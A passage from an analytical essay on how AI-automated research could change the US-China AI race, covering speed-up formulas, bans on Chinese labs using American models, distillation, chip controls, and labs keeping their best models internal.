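The speed-up formula for coding agents also works for research as a whole, with *s* as the share of the work that agents do and *a* as their speed relative to people:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/a}$$

The table compares a lab whose agents work four times as fast as people with one whose agents work twice as fast. The values are illustrative, since nobody has measured *a* for American and Chinese agents doing AI research.

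| Share automated (*s*) | Speed-up with the better agent (*a* = 4) | Speed-up with the weaker agent (*a* = 2) | Months the second lab needs to match a year at the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.33 | 14.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 20.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

Having the better agent is worth less than a month a year when agents do a quarter of the work, and more than eight months when they do nine tenths. The agents are the same in both rows, so an access ban that hardly matters in 2026 could matter a great deal later, even if the gap between Chinese and American models stays the same.

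METR's findings roughly place Anthropic in this table. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, it has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. Even infinitely fast agents can't speed research up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), so agents must be doing at least 44% of the work. With *a* = 4, the share would be about 60%, and a rival with the weaker agent would need about 15 months to match a year of Anthropic's progress. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 implies a share of about a third. These figures treat benchmark progress as a measure of research speed, which is a big simplification.

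Some observers expect the share to rise quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But that would require models to become good at judgement, the part of research where METR found them weakest.

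The formula leaves out that a lag also lowers *s*, because a weaker agent can't do some tasks at all. With *s* = 0.8 and *a* = 2, the second lab's speed-up would be 1.67 instead of 1.8.

#### What happens to China's researchers

China's many researchers are an advantage while people do much of the work. Lambert considers the talent around Tsinghua University in Beijing central to Z.ai's success. Suppose a Chinese lab with the weaker agent hires enough people to do the human share of the work twice as fast. When agents do half the research, the extra people raise the lab's speed-up from 1.33 to 2, above the American lab's 1.6. When agents do nine tenths, the extra people raise it only from 1.8 to 2, far below the American lab's 3.1.

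The example favors the Chinese lab, because doubling a team rarely halves the time a project takes. Still, automation makes a large workforce less useful as a substitute for good agents.

Automating research makes a few people with excellent judgement more important. If AI does 90% of the work four times as fast (*s* = 0.9, *a* = 4), the tenth left to humans takes up 31% of the remaining time. American labs have an advantage in recruiting such people. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. It adds that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay.

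### Denying an agent is easier than denying a teacher

A lab that only wants training data can gather it through many resellers, in any order, and lose some of it without much harm.

Using Claude as a research agent is much harder to hide, because the agent has to keep working for hours. A thousand agents each sending one request a minute would send 1.44 million a day, more than twice the daily average for the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. If Anthropic suspended the lab's accounts halfway through, the research would stop.

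Anthropic's ability to monitor use of Claude also has part of the effect of a ban, since a careful lab will keep its most valuable research off Claude even if it can get an account. Alibaba reportedly banned Claude Code over security concerns, so a further restriction on Claude as a coding tool should make little difference to it.

Labs can get around this through distillation. A lab can collect Claude's answers through resellers, train its own agent on them and run it privately. This agent will usually be weaker and older than the latest Claude, but Anthropic can't watch it or switch it off. If the US government wants to deny Chinese labs American research agents, it has to stop distillation too, or accept that they will have agents a few months behind.

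Kevin Xu suggests in Interconnected that allowing some distillation might help keep a competitor behind, because a student model can't become more capable than its teacher. But Xu doesn't fully trust this argument. As long as people build the models, Xu expects smart, hardworking students to overtake their teachers eventually, whether or not distillation continues.

### Why chips are the stronger chokepoint

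China can replace American models much more easily than it can replace American chips. Xu thinks a domestic training-data industry would be far easier to build than the advanced lithography machines that print circuits on the best chips. Models also seem far easier to build than those machines, since several Chinese companies already make good ones.

| | Advanced chips | American models |
|---|---|---|
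| Chinese substitute | Huawei's chips, which are scarce and hard to use fully | Models a few months behind |
| What remains after a cut-off | Chips already delivered | Code already written and models already distilled |
| Ways round a ban | Smuggling, renting abroad | False accounts, resellers |
| What the supplier can see | Little after the sale | Every request |

Chip controls are evaded too. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) paper, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. But a smuggler has to buy and move every chip, while a lab can copy a stolen or distilled model at almost no cost.

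#### Borrowed computing power

The two kinds of access overlap, because a lab that uses Claude is also using an American company's chips. Suppose a lab uses all of its 10,000 chips for experiments while its researchers rely on Claude. If a Chinese agent would need 2,000 chips to do the same work, a lab cut off from Claude would lose a fifth of its experiments, as well as the difference in quality between the agents.

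A lab needs enough chips as well as good agents. An agent might propose 100 experiments a day, but if the lab can run only ten, most will wait in a queue. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a shortage of chips would be a serious limit.

Scarce chips also reduce the harm from losing a better agent. Suppose that running experiments, which agents can't speed up, takes 40% of a project's time at an American lab and 70% at a Chinese lab with fewer chips. Agents do the rest at both. By the speed-up formula, the American lab works 1.82 times as fast with the better agent and 1.43 times as fast with the weaker one, a difference of 27%. The Chinese lab works 1.29 or 1.18 times as fast, a difference of only 10%. Apart from the computing power that the lab can no longer borrow, restricting models therefore adds less if Washington has already restricted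 chips effectively than if it hasn't.

Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power. This rules out the strongest claims that experiments will hold back automated research, but Davidson thinks a shortage could still appear later. MiniMax and Z.ai, which have far less computing power than Anthropic, could run short much sooner.

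Several think tanks treat computing power as central to American strategy. Lennart Heim argued for RAND in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Chinese models would probably match American ones, but that America would keep an advantage in its total stock of chips, which determines how many copies of a model a country can run. The Institute for Progress, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), opposed sales of a version of Nvidia's newest chips because those sales would shrink that advantage.

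Their case becomes stronger if AI does the research, because labs then need chips to run the researchers as well as the experiments. Epoch AI warns that frontier companies could widen their lead by running more of the best AIs, even if the ratio of American to Chinese computing power stayed the same. In April 2026 it thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

### Models that never leave the company

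A company can deny access most completely by not releasing a model, which leaves resellers with no access to sell and competitors with no outputs to distil. Epoch AI lists this among the limits of distillation, since frontier labs could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers.

American labs already keep their best models to themselves to some extent. Lambert thinks it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better models internally than Z.ai or Moonshot. If Anthropic's head start of about three and a half months with Mythos Preview is typical, a Chinese lab that is three months behind on public models is actually six and a half months behind. The best American models could then complete tasks 3.5 times as long as the Chinese lab's models can, rather than 1.8 times.

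AI companies also use their own models on a different scale from their customers. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that they run their own AIs with something like 10,000 times the computing power ordinary users have. The number is a loose guess, but a subscription to Claude is still very different from having Anthropic's data centres to run it on.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause is not aimed at China. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research. But that delay is short if a pause lasts for months, and everyone outside the company falls further behind the people inside it.

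Denying access in this way shuts out American start-ups, universities and allied governments as well as Chinese labs, so a government could hardly present it as a policy towards China alone. A company would need another source of income to keep it up for long.

Secrecy may also slow rivals by keeping them from learning that a breakthrough is possible. When one lab shows that something can be done, others work hard to repeat it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Anthropic seems to think research knowledge is worth protecting this way, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

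#### The advantage of releasing early

Withholding a model from users hinders research if self-improvement depends on what they do with it. Customers bring problems that a company's own staff would never think of, and their corrections can become training data. Lambert argues that if self-improvement needs such data, Chinese labs' faster release cycle could give them a massive advantage. Chinese models would also stay competitive for longer before the next American release, which would bring their makers more customers and data.

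If a lab can do the work internally on tasks that a program checks, it needs users much less and loses little by withholding the model. Improving training software is probably work of this kind. Customer data is probably more useful for improving a model that advises doctors or designs products. A company could therefore release its general assistant and keep a model specialised in AI research to itself, while losing fairly little useful data.

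Open-weight models limit how much of a chokepoint access to American models can become. A lab that can download a strong Chinese model does not need an American company's permission to use it, and can keep the model even if its maker later stops releasing weights. But open weights provide no access to the models American companies withhold. If those companies keep their best systems internal for longer, an open-weight model that looks close to the public frontier may be far behind the best unreleased models.

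### Who loses more from denial

Anthropic can afford to lose Chinese-controlled customers, but a wider policy could cost more. The June order on Fable 5 shut out every foreigner, so a company in Paris or Tokyo has reason to question whether it can rely on American models. If such customers switch to Chinese models as a precaution, Chinese labs gain revenue they can use to rent more computing power.

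Denying access to American models may also strengthen Chinese substitutes. Farrell and Newman expected states vulnerable to a chokepoint to look for ways around it, as Russia did when it built its own bank-messaging system. Chinese companies have a similar reason to improve their own agents, and each engineer whom Anthropic turns away is a possible customer for Qoder or ZCode. *Full Stack* (2025), a RAND paper on China's industrial policy, predicted that Beijing's support for research, talent and computing would speed up Chinese AI development.

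Analysts who want tighter limits on access can accept this. Fedasiuk expects such limits only to slow Chinese progress. A slowdown would matter more if automation were advancing fast, because a delay of a few months would then mean a larger gap in ability. Xu, by contrast, thinks that delaying or restricting models such as Mythos and Fable would change little, because many Chinese labs don't need the shortcut.

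The effect of a ban on using American models for research would depend on timing. In 2026, when people still choose the research directions and Chinese models are good enough for much of the coding, a ban would probably delay Chinese labs by weeks or a few months a year. It would be most effective if AI research became almost fully automated before Chinese agents caught up. It would be least effective if Washington imposed it years earlier, because Chinese companies would have time to prepare.

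#### Limits on Chinese models

Beijing has considered restricting access to Chinese models. Reuters reported on 7 July 2026, according to RANE, that Chinese officials had met domestic AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. Officials also said they could make the theft or leak of Chinese model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law. They were still discussing which models to cover.

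China could hardly hold back OpenAI or Anthropic by restricting open-weight releases, because both have better models of their own. The restrictions would hurt companies such as Cursor, which built its coding model on Kimi, and users in countries that want an alternative to American services. Some of them might return to American companies as a result.

Such restrictions could also hurt Chinese labs. These labs learn from each other's published models, and a licensing system would slow that unless it let them keep sharing within China. A lab that lost access to Claude would then find it harder to distill a domestic competitor's model instead. Beijing also couldn't recall the copies of Kimi and GLM that people abroad have already downloaded, so any restriction would affect only later models.
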